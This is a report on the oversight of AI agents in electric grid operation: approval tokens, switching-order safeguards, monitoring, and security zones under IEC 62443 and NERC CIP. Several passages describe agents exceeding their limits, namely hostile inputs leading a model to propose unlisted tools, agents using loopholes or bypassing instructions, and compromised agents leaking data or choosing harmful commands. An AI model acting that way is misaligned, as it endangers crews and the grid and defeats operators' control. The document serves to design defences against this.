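It is less clear whether a particular agent counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and an agent that switches lines near working crews seems to meet it. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that reroutes power to cut costs fits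 the definition better than the recital. One that only looks up procedures probably falls outside both, and the Act also exempts some systems that do preparatory work for a human assessment. A company that gives an agent more authority will find it harder to argue that the Act's high-risk rules do not apply.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

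### How software can enforce approval

A written rule that operators must approve commands does not by itself stop an agent that can reach the equipment without going through an operator. A program can enforce the rule, as in the software layer that Mylonas and colleagues built around a language model, introduced in the previous section. The layer sits between the model and a simulation of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses and 46 lines.

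1. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format. The layer reads the proposal as data and never runs it as code.
2. The layer checks that the requested tool is on a list of nine and that the details are valid. It rejects a simulation for a date that does not exist, for example.
3. If the tool has no side effects, the layer runs it and returns a summary to the model.
4. If the tool has side effects, the layer stops, creates a single-use approval token and shows the operator a description of the action.
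5. The operator confirms through a separate control on the screen. Typing "approved" into the chat has no effect.
6. The layer checks that the token belongs to this user, session, tool and set of details, and that it is less than 300 seconds old. It then marks the token as used and runs exactly that action.

The layer also ends each request after five steps. Without such a limit, an agent could keep calling tools indefinitely.

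The token prevents the agent from substituting another command for the one the operator approved. If an operator approves an outage of line 12, the agent cannot use the token for line 13, use it twice or save it for the next shift, and no other user can redeem it.

The study's 118 tasks included 12 ordinary requests that needed approval and 14 tasks with hostile or corrupted inputs. Four language models each ran every task three times, and all the rules held in all 1,416 runs. Only 180 of those runs required approval, so the evidence for the approval rule is more limited than the total suggests. With no failures in 180 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7% at the 95% confidence level.

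In a separate set of 590 runs with one model, hostile inputs led it to propose tools outside the list 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt. The researchers also switched off one protection at a time. Without the check on details, half of the 36 malformed requests went through. Without the step limit, one run reached 14 tool calls. Without the approval step, all 45 actions that needed approval went ahead, as they had when the researchers removed the whole layer.

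None of these actions touched live equipment. The three tools that needed approval were a simulation of a line outage and two programs that start a forecast. The layer would probably handle a breaker command in the same way, but the token is tied to the details of the action and not to the state of the grid. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, report that transmission control rooms typically calculate a state estimate within 60 seconds, so a control room could produce five new estimates before a token expires. For real equipment, a token should also lapse when a relevant flow or switch position changes by more than a set amount.

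### Whether the approval is a good decision

The experiment had no human operators either. A test program approved the proposals, so the results show that the software waits for approval, but not how well a person would judge the proposals. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed an outage of one line although the user had asked for two. The layer correctly held the proposal for approval, but only an attentive person would have noticed the missing line.

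Errors in the preceding analysis may be harder to spot. In 11 of 310 ordinary analysis runs, the model chose the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records. In three of these, it simulated the wrong hour, so the figures were accurate but not for the hour requested. An operator planning a switching operation for three o'clock might read "no violations" without noticing that the result was for two o'clock. The layer prints the time and source next to each value, so an operator who checks them can see the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to measure whether real operators catch such mistakes in a control-room simulation.

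Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that operators will always catch an agent's errors. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed a wrong recommendation from the aid even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Certified operators have far more training than these students, so the percentages don't apply to them, but an operator who approves an agent's proposals faces much the same situation.

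Direct evidence from grid control rooms is scarce. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study how operators use such recommendations, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A neural network recommends remedies for possible contingencies, and an operator decides what to do on a simulated grid. The researchers time each decision and track changes in trust and mental workload through questionnaires and variations in the operator's heartbeat. They piloted the method with a single participant, too few to estimate how often operators accept bad advice.

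A contingency often has several acceptable remedies, so researchers cannot simply mark an operator's approval right or wrong. Wenskovitch and colleagues instead score how far the grid is outside its limits and how many changes the operator made to bring it back. Utilities could use these scores to detect when operators approve bad commands and when they reject good advice because they distrust the software. During an emergency, rejecting good advice could be as harmful as approving a bad command.

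Emergencies also leave operators the least time for each decision. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators in the Texas winter storm of 2021 may have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, compared with about 1,000 a day normally. They based the estimate on the size of the network, not a count of alarms, but even a tenth as many would be too many to read. Alarms that require no action add to operators' fatigue and make important alarms easier to miss. Operators learn to clear routine messages quickly, and they may treat approval requests the same way. An agent is likely to make most of its proposals during emergencies, because that is when the most operating limits are at risk of being exceeded.

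Operators may also gradually lose situational awareness. CIGRE warns that less human oversight can reduce people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. An operator who used to work out remedies and now only approves them is still certified and authorized, but has less reason to study the grid between proposals.

### Sixty proposals an hour

If an agent makes 60 proposals an hour and one operator has to approve them, the operator has one minute for each and no time for phone calls or alarms. A single GridMind contingency study could take longer than that just to run, and CAISO's analysts spent roughly three and a half minutes on each outage request.

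If a proper review takes four minutes, reviewing 60 proposals an hour would fully occupy four operators. An operator working alone would have one minute for each proposal and would review less thoroughly. Suppose 2% of the proposals are wrong, and a four-minute review catches three-quarters of those while a one-minute review catches a quarter. The wrong commands that get through would then rise from 0.3 to 0.9 an hour. These catch rates are guesses, and a utility would have to measure its own.

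Slowing the agent down to 12 proposals an hour seems to solve the problem, since 48 minutes of review fit into an hour. But proposals do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average time a proposal waits before the operator starts on it:

average wait = b × s / (2 × (1 − b))

where s is the review time and b is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With s at four minutes and b at 80%, the average wait is eight minutes. Including the review, a proposal takes 12 minutes on average, by which time a five-minute token has expired. At five proposals an hour, the wait falls to one minute and the total to five, so many tokens would still expire. A company would probably have to allow a longer lifetime, which makes it more important that the token lapses when the grid changes.

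A better agent makes fewer errors, but each one is harder for the operator to catch. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who reviews 60 an hour will see a wrong one about every 17 hours, and few people stay alert for that long between errors. Airports address the same problem in baggage screening by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans. A utility could mix in deliberately wrong test proposals that the release check never forwards, even if the operator approves them. This would keep operators alert and let the utility measure how many errors they catch in real work, though it should suspend the tests during emergencies.

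### Fewer approvals and better ones

Operators can reduce the workload by approving related commands as a batch. If twelve inverter settings together lower the voltage in one district, an operator might review them as a single plan in ten minutes instead of spending 48 minutes on the separate commands. The token would have to cover the complete list in order, so that the agent could not add a thirteenth command. However, an operator can miss one harmful command among eleven routine ones. Batching also requires the release check to test the grid after every step, not only at the end. If one step fails, the approval for the remaining steps should lapse.

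Pre-approved ranges save more time. Suppose 50 of the 60 hourly proposals are small voltage adjustments within a band that engineers have already studied. If an operator approves the band in advance, they have six minutes to review each of the other ten proposals. For the 50 adjustments, the agent works at level 4. A competent person with the proper authority still sets the band and is responsible for it, but nobody checks current conditions when the agent sends a command.

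The range therefore needs conditions that replace that look. It could expire at the end of the shift, apply only while the grid is in its normal state, and exclude equipment where a crew is working. It should also cap the number of adjustments per hour, because some voltage-control equipment wears with each operation. This is probably the best available remedy for routine commands. One-minute approvals of harmless adjustments add little safety and use up attention that operators need for dangerous commands.

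Displays that are independent of the agent improve the approvals that remain. The agent normally chooses which facts to present in support of its proposal, and the operator may not notice what it left out. An independent display would show information the agent did not select, such as the positions of field crews, other pending commands, a separate meter reading and the release check's own result for the worst contingency. The Mylonas layer is partly independent because it fills in the numbers itself, but the language model still writes the surrounding commentary, so a confident misinterpretation can appear next to correct figures.

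For commands with serious consequences, the screen could also prompt operators to enter the effect they expect before it shows the agent's reasons. This takes extra time, but it makes them look at the grid first. If the display and the agent show different values for an operating limit, NERC's operations standard already requires transmission operators to use the most restrictive one.

### Records of what the agent read and did

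After an approved command goes wrong, investigators need to know whether the operator had good reasons to approve it. The evidence that NERC accepts for most duties in its operations standard includes dated logs, voice recordings and electronic messages. A recorded phone call captures most of what one operator told another, but these kinds of records are less useful when an agent read 30 documents and called six tools before making its proposal, unless the company also saved the documents and the tool calls.

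In October 2026, Wilden quoted the expert who believed that most utilities could not reconstruct this, and reported that companies' inability to audit AI outputs is limiting wider use of the technology. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that reconstruction is difficult because an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, as well as on a model that may answer differently each time. Investigators who run the agent again a week later may get a different proposal, and even an identical one would not prove that both arose for the same reasons.

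A company therefore has to save the evidence when the agent acts. A useful record would contain

- the version of the model, its settings and its instructions
- the documents, measurements and state estimate that the agent read
- every tool call with its details and result
- what the operator saw, how long the proposal was open and what the operator decided
- the result of the release check and the response of the equipment.

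The Mylonas layer stores much of this, including blocked requests and rejected or expired tokens. In all 590 runs of the main test, the stored actions matched those listed in the system's responses. The researchers used these records, rather than the model's account, to judge whether the rules had held. Investigators should also rely on such records, because an agent's explanation of its action is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the action. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

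It would also be valuable to log how long operators view each proposal before deciding on it. If they approved most proposals within three seconds, the company would know before an accident that approval has become a formality. Long viewing times are weaker evidence of careful review, since an operator may have left the window open while taking a phone call.

The records also need to be kept for a long time, because a wrong line rating can go unnoticed for years and affect many proposals in the meantime. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is short for a grid. NERC requires evidence on operators' credentials to be kept for three years or since the last audit, whichever is longer.

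Good records also let investigators assign responsibility fairly. NERC's standards place their duties on companies, while the rule for trainees leaves ultimate responsibility for the work with the supervising operator. If that rule were extended to agents, an operator could be blamed for a command that nobody could have reviewed in the time available. If the log showed that the agent made 60 proposals in the hour before an accident, investigators would have reason to examine the managers who set that pace.

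## Switching orders carried out by an agent

A high-voltage line looks the same whether or not it is energized. Before a crew can touch one, somebody has to disconnect every source of voltage and keep it disconnected until the crew has finished. Because no single command can do this, companies use a switching order, which divides the job into many steps and among several people so that a later step can reveal a mistake in an earlier one.

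### Isolating one line

The Bonneville Power Administration is the federal agency that runs much of the grid in the US Northwest. Its *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) explains the process using a 230-kilovolt line between two substations, Central and East Columbia. The line has a breaker at each end, A-10 at Central and A-3 at East Columbia. Each breaker has disconnectors next to it, which are switches that leave a visible gap in the air but generally cannot interrupt a heavy current safely.

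A certified dispatcher in the control centre directs the work, and a switching operator at each substation carries it out. The crew's leader then receives a clearance, which is the dispatcher's assurance that the line is isolated and that nobody will order it back into service until the leader gives up the clearance. The table combines this example with the sequence that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires in its rule 1910.269.

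| Step | What happens | Error it can catch or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The crew's leader asks for a named line | Switching off the wrong line |
| 2. Write | Each switching operator inspects the equipment and writes the sequence | A forgotten source, or steps in the wrong order |
| 3. Review | The dispatcher goes through the order | The writer's mistakes, or a conflict with other work |
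| 4. Issue | The dispatcher gives permission to start | One end starting too early |
| 5. Repeat back | The switching operator repeats the instruction and the dispatcher confirms it | A misheard number |
| 6. Open the breakers | The dispatcher opens A-10 and A-3 remotely | Opening a disconnector under load |
| 7. Confirm | Staff check the breakers' positions and the current | A breaker that failed to open |
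| 8. Open the disconnectors | The switching operators set the breakers to local control, then open and block the disconnectors | A breaker that closes again |
| 9. Tag | They hang "do not operate" tags | A later command from someone unaware of the crew |
| 10. Hand over | The dispatcher issues the clearance and the crew's leader repeats it back | A crew that believes a different section is dead |
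| 11. Prove dead | The crew tests the conductors with a voltage detector | The wrong line, or an unknown source |
| 12. Earth | The crew connects the conductors to earth | Voltage from a neighbouring line, or accidental re-energizing |

Bonneville has strict rules for both the written switching order and the switching itself. Each step in the order must start on its own line, and nobody may erase or insert anything. Just before moving a switch, the operator must compare the number on the equipment with the number in the order. For a breaker, the operator must also read the meters before and after operating it to see whether the readings changed as expected.

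Steps 11 and 12 protect the crew even if all the earlier steps have failed. If someone closes A-10 by mistake, the earths short-circuit the line, and the relays trip the breaker within a fraction of a second. OSHA requires earthing cables that can carry the largest possible fault current without delaying the trip. The crew must also arrange the earths so that no worker is exposed to a dangerous voltage difference before the breaker trips. Until both steps are complete, the crew must treat the line as live.

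To return the line to service, the crew's leader gets everyone clear, has the earths removed and reports this to the dispatcher, who repeats the report back. The clearance ends only after this exchange. The switching operators then remove the tags and close the disconnectors, and the dispatcher closes the breakers. If an earth were still in place, closing the breakers would cause a short circuit. Under OSHA's rule, only the crew's leader may release the clearance, unless the employer transfers responsibility to someone else. A dispatcher who urgently needs the line can ask the leader to release the clearance but cannot end it alone.

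### Interlocks, double commands and tags

Some of these protections also exist as hardware or software. An interlock prevents a switch from operating unless other switches are in the right position. For example, it stops a disconnector from opening while its breaker is closed, or an earthing switch from closing while the disconnectors are closed. It works the same way whether a person or an agent sends the command. However, an interlock at Central often has no information about the switches at East Columbia, which could still be feeding the line.

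An interlock does not make equipment safe to touch either. *Protection of Hardware* (2016), on the power supplies of particle accelerators, describes interlocks that cut the power when someone opens a cabinet door. Staff still may not work inside until they have locked out the sources, tested for voltage and attached earths. Each lock carries the name of the person who installed it, and only that person may remove it.

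Select-before-operate guards against a command that reaches the wrong device. The control server first sends a message that selects breaker A-10. The remote terminal unit reserves the breaker and reports which device it has selected. The server then sends the order to open, which takes effect only if it matches the selection and arrives within a set time. This exposes a garbled address before any breaker moves. The pause between the two messages also gives a human operator a chance to notice that the wrong symbol is highlighted. An agent's software can send the second message milliseconds after the first. If the agent chose the wrong breaker, both messages will name that breaker and the check will pass.

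Tags warn people, and many SCADA systems also reject commands to a device with a tag on its symbol. Utilities add physical blocks. Bonneville's operators turn a switch at the substation that cuts off remote control of the breaker. At SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, *Substation Switching Procedures* requires a field worker to unlock and reconnect a switch's linkage before the control room can close it. An agent cannot close the switch remotely while the linkage is disconnected.

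OSHA's rule already covers agents that carry out switching orders. Employers must tag remotely and automatically controlled switches at the point of control, and disable the remote or automatic feature wherever the design allows. An agent's access to the control server counts as such a feature regardless of how the agent makes decisions.

A company could overlook this in another of Bonneville's examples. While a crew works on one section of a group of capacitors, which support the voltage, staff switch the substation's other capacitors from automatic voltage control to manual. They also hang caution tags that read "Notify workers to stand clear before closing this switch." The manual setting stops a conventional controller but not an agent that adjusts voltage through the control server, and the agent may never read the tag. The company would have to add the agent to the controls that staff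 switch off, or make the release check block commands to any device with a caution tag.

### Drafting and reviewing the order

Drafting is probably the safest role for an agent, because people can catch a mistake in the ten steps that follow. Most of the research comes from China, where utilities call a switching order an operation ticket and have long used software to generate it from templates and rules. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a large model to such rules in *Large Model-Driven Task Generation and Multidimensional Verification for Power Grid Operation*. A rule program first screens the situation, the model then generates the task, and further checks compare the result with electrical measurements, the grid's layout, stability limits and operating rules. The paper's headline figure of 94.35% measures how accurately the method recognizes features of grid data, not the share of orders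 that are correct.

A switching order is safe only if it lists every point from which voltage could reach the line. If a draft lists three of a line's four sources, the line stays live. Language models have had trouble tracing such connections on large networks. *Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering* (2026) tested a model on grid descriptions in a standard industry format. When a simple method filled the available space with network data, the model answered 12% of the questions that required following several connections on one large network, and none on another. Most of these errors occurred because the relevant data had been cut off. A better method of selecting data still left more than half of the counting questions on the large networks unanswered.

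The same study found that when language models built the description of the grid themselves, they moved values between components with similar names. Substations have many such components. At Central, the example order includes the A-10 Line Side Disconnect and the A-10 Auxiliary Bus Disconnect but not the A-10 Main Bus Disconnect.

If the records are complete and correct, a conventional program can find the isolation points exactly. It starts at the line, follows every connection outwards, and stops on each branch at the first switch that staff can open, block and tag. If a branch reaches a source before it reaches such a switch, the program rejects the plan. The agent can then put the steps into words and add instructions specific to the substation. *Research and Application of Intelligent Anti-Misoperation Technology for Substation Switching Operation* (2024) takes a related approach,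 generating switching sequences from a map of the equipment and the rules against misoperation. Neither method will find a customer's unregistered emergency generator, which is one reason the crew tests for voltage.

Developers can also restrict what a draft may contain. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to choose which lines to open during shutoffs that reduce wildfire risk. The model writes its plan in a fixed grammar that other programs can parse and check. The grammar has no command to close a line, so the plan cannot put voltage on a line that a crew is repairing, though it can still cut off customers.

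In *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues propose a language model for the reviewing role, which would check dispatch operations against the regulations. They argue that these checks are now slow and limited in accuracy because they rely heavily on dispatchers' expertise, and that rule-based programs work poorly when the regulations change often. State Grid's research institute in Gansu province has applied for a patent on a related method, *An operation order checking method based on a knowledge graph* (2026).

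Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a reviewer. If 4% of drafts contain an error, a program that approves everything is 96% accurate but catches no errors. A utility needs to know what share of the wrong orders the reviewer rejects, as it does with human operators. That share will be lower if the drafter and reviewer rely on the same incorrect switch record.

Two of Bonneville's rules would suit orders written by agents, and a company could apply them without rewording the procedure. The first requires the switching operator to inspect the equipment, which an agent in a data centre cannot do, before asking the dispatcher for approval. The second requires operators who carry out an order that someone else wrote to review it first and initial it to show that they understand and agree.

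### Issuing instructions and repeating them back

In three-part communication, one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2015 order *Communications Reliability Standards* approved a NERC standard that makes this practice mandatory for grid companies. The standard also requires fixed communication protocols, training, and a yearly assessment of whether staff follow the protocols.

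The standard is written for instructions between people. *COM-002-4*, as published by WECC, the reliability body for western North America, applies the repeat-back duty in emergencies to "oral two-party, person-to-person" instructions and excludes written ones, so it would not cover text that an agent sends to a field worker's tablet. The NERC definition quoted in SnoPUD's *B Communications* also excludes discussions of possible options, so an agent's recommendation needs no repeat-back until an operator turns it into a command. Companies can close this gap by requiring a repeat-back for every switching instruction, whether it comes from a person or an agent.

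Software can improve the exchange when a person receives the instruction. *基于机器学习的电力系统操作票语音指令识别的应用研究* (2024) describes a speech-recognition program that Lu, Wang and colleagues designed for switching work at a State Grid company in Shanghai. The operator has to repeat each instruction correctly twice before carrying it out. The program compares words, so it can detect that someone said A-13 instead of A-10, but not whether the operator is standing in front of the right breaker.

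A repeat-back from an agent provides less assurance. Any program can return the text it received, which proves only that the message arrived intact. A person who repeats "open the A-10 Line Side Disconnect" may stop halfway because a colleague is standing underneath it. The dispatcher's system could come closer to testing the agent's understanding by withholding some information and asking for it. Before step 6, the agent might have to report the current flowing through A-10, the flow it expects on the neighbouring lines afterwards, and the next condition it will check. A separate program would compare the answers with its own calculation. Correct answers would show that the agent has the right device and an accurate picture of the grid, while an incorrect one would reveal a misunderstanding. The check would not detect a person standing under the disconnector.

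### Executing the steps

An agent with access to SCADA could carry out steps 6 and 7, and part of step 8 where the disconnectors have motors. Robots may take over some of the work inside substations. *Power Robot Operation Ticket Intelligent Understanding and Execution System* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a statistical estimate of the model's uncertainty. Depending on that estimate, the robot works alone, works under supervision, asks for confirmation at each step or calls an expert. On 800 real tickets from 220 and 500 kilovolt substations, the system interpreted 95.8% correctly, executed 92.4% successfully and identified 94.5% of the risks.

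A success rate of 92.4% is good for a task with many steps. If a ticket has 12 steps and each succeeds independently, that rate requires 99.3% per step, since 0.993 to the 12th power is about 0.92. But it would still mean roughly 60 failures in 800 tickets. If the robot stops in front of a stiff handle, the crew loses an hour, but if it opens the wrong disconnector under load, the arc can destroy equipment and injure anyone nearby. A utility should count these two kinds of failure separately before it lets a robot work alone.

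If a parallel line trips between steps 5 and 6, after the repeat-back but before the breakers open, the order may no longer be safe even though its wording is still correct. In the earlier example with four parallel lines, carrying out the order would now leave only two in service, which is not N-1 secure. A dispatcher would hear the alarm and wait, but an agent needs an explicit condition, so the release check should repeat the N-1 test immediately before step 6 and suspend the order if the test fails.

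Once the breakers are open, the remaining steps hardly change grid flows, and the main danger is to the crew. If another line trips after step 10, the grid may urgently need the line that the crew is working on. An agent assigned to restore N-1 security would find that closing A-10 and A-3 solves the problem in its network model. Bonneville allows dispatchers to issue emergency orders while another switching order is in progress, but the clearance still holds. The release check must also enforce the clearance and block any command to close the breakers, however severe the overload elsewhere.

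Agents also tend to change their plans as they go. GridDebugAgent, the grid-repair agent from Rojas and colleagues, tries one action after another until the violations are gone. An operator carrying out a switching order may not do this. Under Bonneville's procedure, nobody may change an order after approval, and an operator who finds a disconnector in an unexpected position must stop and consult the dispatcher.

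The rule matters because a sensible improvisation can endanger someone the agent does not know about. Suppose the A-10 Line Side Disconnect jams. The agent could instead isolate the line at the A-10 Main Bus Disconnect, on the far side of the breaker, and the network model would show the line de-energized either way. But in Bonneville's second example, another crew wants to apply a test voltage to breaker A-10 during the same outage. That voltage would reach the line where the first crew is working, because the Line Side Disconnect, which the original plan opened to separate the two crews, would still be closed.

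A program can enforce the ban on changes by storing the approved order outside the agent and accepting only the next step on the list. The agent may stop at any time or draft a new order, which then goes back to step 2. It should not automatically undo completed steps, because closing a switch again may be more dangerous than leaving the job half done. Bonneville makes one exception for people, which allows any switching operator to de-energize equipment and do whatever switching is necessary when life or property is in danger. A company could give an agent a narrower exception that allows it only to open breakers.

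### What only the crew can know

SCADA shows a disconnector's position from a contact on its mechanism. If a rod breaks, the contact can indicate "open" while the blade on one phase is still closed. Many hand-operated switches have no sensor at all, so the screen shows the position someone last reported by radio. Portable earths generally do not appear in SCADA measurements until someone energizes the line. SnoPUD's *Clearance Procedures for District Employees* therefore require a visible gap at each isolation point. In its *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, the field worker also verifies that the switch is open before removing the tags and reconnecting the motor.

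An agent that fills such gaps with the most likely value will usually be right, which makes its errors hard to detect. The release check should instead treat an unconfirmed switch as closed when the crew needs isolation, and treat an earth as still attached when someone wants to energize the line but no one has reported removing it. This will cause delays when a worker forgets to report, but a phone call resolves them.

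| Protection | What a program can enforce | What depends on a person on site |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Accept only the next approved step | Notice damage, or a colleague in the way |
| Isolation | Keep a disconnector shut until its breaker reports open | See the gap on all three phases and block the switch |
| Tags | Refuse remote commands to a tagged device | Hang the tags and disconnect the linkage |
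| Proving dead | Refuse the handover while any meter shows voltage | Test the conductor at the place of work |
| Earthing | Refuse to energize a line with an earth on record | Attach the earths, and remove every one |
| Release | Accept a release only from the crew's leader | Make sure that everyone is clear |

Cameras and robots could take over some of the tasks in the right-hand column, such as checking the gap. US law leaves less room to automate voltage tests and earthing, because OSHA's rule describes both as the work of employees. The crew also has the best reason to do them carefully. A company that uses agents to reduce field visits should keep those in which someone blocks a switch by hand. One faulty software update could disable every protection in the middle column at once, but a disconnected linkage would still keep the switch open.

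## IEC 62443 zones and where an agent may sit

An agent that drafts or carries out switching orders needs network connections to its sources of information and, at higher authority levels, to the equipment. IEC 62443 is the main international standard for deciding which connections a control system should have. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop the series. They wrote it for process plants, and the energy sector has since adopted it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

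### How a company draws the zones

ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance, defines a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk, function, location or required access. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. IEC explains that a conduit can correspond to the network protocol between two zones. In practice, a conduit is often a firewall rule that lets two named servers exchange measurements in one protocol and blocks all other traffic.

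Part 3-2 of the series describes the risk assessment that produces this map.

1. Identify the system and its connections, including outside services.
2. Make a first estimate of the cybersecurity risk.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
4. Compare the estimated risk with the risk the company can tolerate.
5. If the risk is too high, assess the zones and conduits in detail and set a target security level for each.
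6. Write down the requirements, assumptions and constraints.
7. Obtain the approval of the company that owns the equipment.

Each company chooses its own method of estimating risk, so two utilities could draw different zones around the same agent. However, Part 3-2 requires or recommends separating business systems from control systems, and keeping safety systems, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices on external networks each apart from the rest. An agent that reads company email and also operates switches crosses the most basic of these separations, the one between business and control systems.

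The security levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand.

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and high motivation |

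The risk assessment sets a target level for each zone. A product's capability level is the level it can reach if engineers configure it properly. The achieved level is what the installed system provides in operation. A control centre with a target of 3 might have a firewall capable of 3 but achieve only 1 because someone left a test connection open.

An agent fits poorly into this ranking because it may know control systems as well as a level 3 attacker without intending harm. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents may use loopholes to achieve their goals in unintended ways, and may even bypass instructions. A level 1 zone, designed to withstand accidents, might not withstand one caused by such a capable program.

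The series sorts its technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements.

| Foundational requirement | Meaning | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Establish who or what is connecting | The agent has its own login |
| 2. Use control | Limit what each user may do | It can read feeder flows but cannot change relay settings |
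| 3. System integrity | Prevent unauthorized changes | Staff can detect a replaced model |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Keep information secret | Grid data stay out of a supplier's logs |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Limit traffic between zones | Only approved conduits are open |
| 6. Timely response to events | Notice violations and react | A series of refused commands raises an alarm |
| 7. Resource availability | Keep the system running under load or attack | The agent can make only so many requests a minute |

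A zone's security level is a list of seven numbers, one for each heading, and the numbers can differ. In IEC's example, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), confidentiality is the fourth number and needs only level 1. That level may be reasonable for a substation whose readings stay on site, but a company should reconsider it when an agent starts copying those readings into requests to an outside model.

*Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues that the series needs to cover conduits in particular in more detail. It proposes principles for building them and a procedure for connecting zones with different security levels. An agent that combines office data with grid data needs such a connection.

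### The North American perimeter

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind the companies that run the high-voltage grid. The standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact, according to the harm their loss or misuse could cause. Under CIP-005, networks with high- or medium-impact systems need an electronic security perimeter, a logical border that traffic may cross only at identified access points. The company must have a reason for each kind of traffic it permits. In IEC 62443 terms, the perimeter surrounds a zone and the access points control its conduits.

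These standards do not ban AI agents from the perimeter. FERC notes in a filing on their paperwork that they are results-based and do not specify a technology. But they were written with people and conventional programs in mind. A person who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate system and prove their identity in more than one way. NERC calls this interactive remote access, and its long-standing definition covers access by a person and excludes communication between systems. A company could therefore argue that an agent logging in by itself is exempt, even though the agent may be able to do everything a remote engineer can. It would be safer to treat the agent as a remote user.

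FERC has approved three relevant changes since mid-2025. The first, in June 2025, concerned monitoring inside the perimeter. The other two came on 19 March 2026, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) and *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

| Change | What it does | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring (CIP-015-1) | Requires companies to look for unusual traffic inside the perimeter | October 2028 for control centres, October 2030 for other covered sites |
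| Virtualization (11 standards, including CIP-005-8) | Accommodates virtual machines and security models that do not rely on a perimeter | First quarter that starts at least 24 months after the order takes effect, probably July 2028, with early adoption possible |
| Low-impact systems (CIP-003-11) | Requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic | Approval took effect on 26 May 2026, and NERC's implementation plan sets the companies' own deadline |

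Internal monitoring will be harder with an agent. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) notes that OT networks change little, which makes it easier to define normal behaviour and detect deviations. An agent that calls different tools every day will either set off false alarms or force the company to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. A misled agent would also be hard to detect because it would use its ordinary tools and permitted protocols, and the guide describes the same difficulty with human intruders who use software already on the network. Agents are better monitored with what the guide calls specification-based detection, in which engineers define the valid behaviours in advance and everything else raises an alarm.

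Two members of the public told FERC that the low-impact standard did not go far enough. Tammer Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect malicious traffic but sets no general duty to respond. Michael Ravnitzky wanted mandatory network segmentation, because an intruder could move from a weak site to an important one. FERC approved the standard unchanged, partly because NERC is already studying these risks. Both objections are stronger if a company connects one agent to hundreds of small sites, since the agent then links systems that used to be separate.

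Many likely uses of agents fall outside the stricter rules. The American Public Power Association quotes a finding from NERC's January 2026 roadmap that a growing portion of OT important to grid operations lies outside the medium-impact and high-impact standards. The CIP standards cover the high-voltage grid, so most distribution equipment is outside them. A town's distribution company may therefore have to rely on IEC 62443 and its own judgement when deciding where to put an agent.

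### Three places for the same agent

A utility might use an agent to draft feeder reconfigurations. A feeder is a distribution line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. If one feeder is close to overload, the utility can close one switch and open another so that a neighbouring feeder supplies some of its customers. The agent needs weather forecasts to predict demand, work orders to see where crews are, email to read crews' reports of delays, and live grid data to track flows and switch positions. Only the grid data come from the control zone. The weather forecasts come from the internet, and almost anyone can send the utility an email.

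In the first placement, the agent runs on the business network and receives a continuous copy of the grid data from the control zone. The data passes through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction, so nothing can return to the control zone. The agent writes a plan, and an operator who agrees with it enters the commands on a separate screen.

In the second placement, the agent runs in a buffer zone between the business network and the control zone. Office information and grid data both flow into the buffer. The agent can send only typed commands towards the equipment, meaning messages with a few fixed fields, such as the switch, the action and an expiry time, and no free text. These commands go to a release check, which sits in its own zone and which the agent cannot alter.

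The third placement puts the agent inside the control zone, next to the control server. Its weather data, work orders and email then have to come in from outside the zone.

| | Business network | Buffer zone | Control zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Office information and a copy of the grid data | Copies of both, and the input of the release check | The control server and possibly other control devices |
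| Open conduits | Control zone to business network, outward only | Business network to buffer, control zone to buffer, and buffer to release check for typed commands | Business network to control zone, inward, with free text |
| What a mistaken agent could do | Draft a bad plan that an operator may adopt | Propose a bad command that the check may miss | Switch the wrong feeder |
| What a compromised agent could do | Leak data and write misleading plans | Leak data, flood the check with requests and choose the most harmful commands it allows | Send any command that the devices accept, and interfere with other control systems |
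| Highest possible authority level | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |

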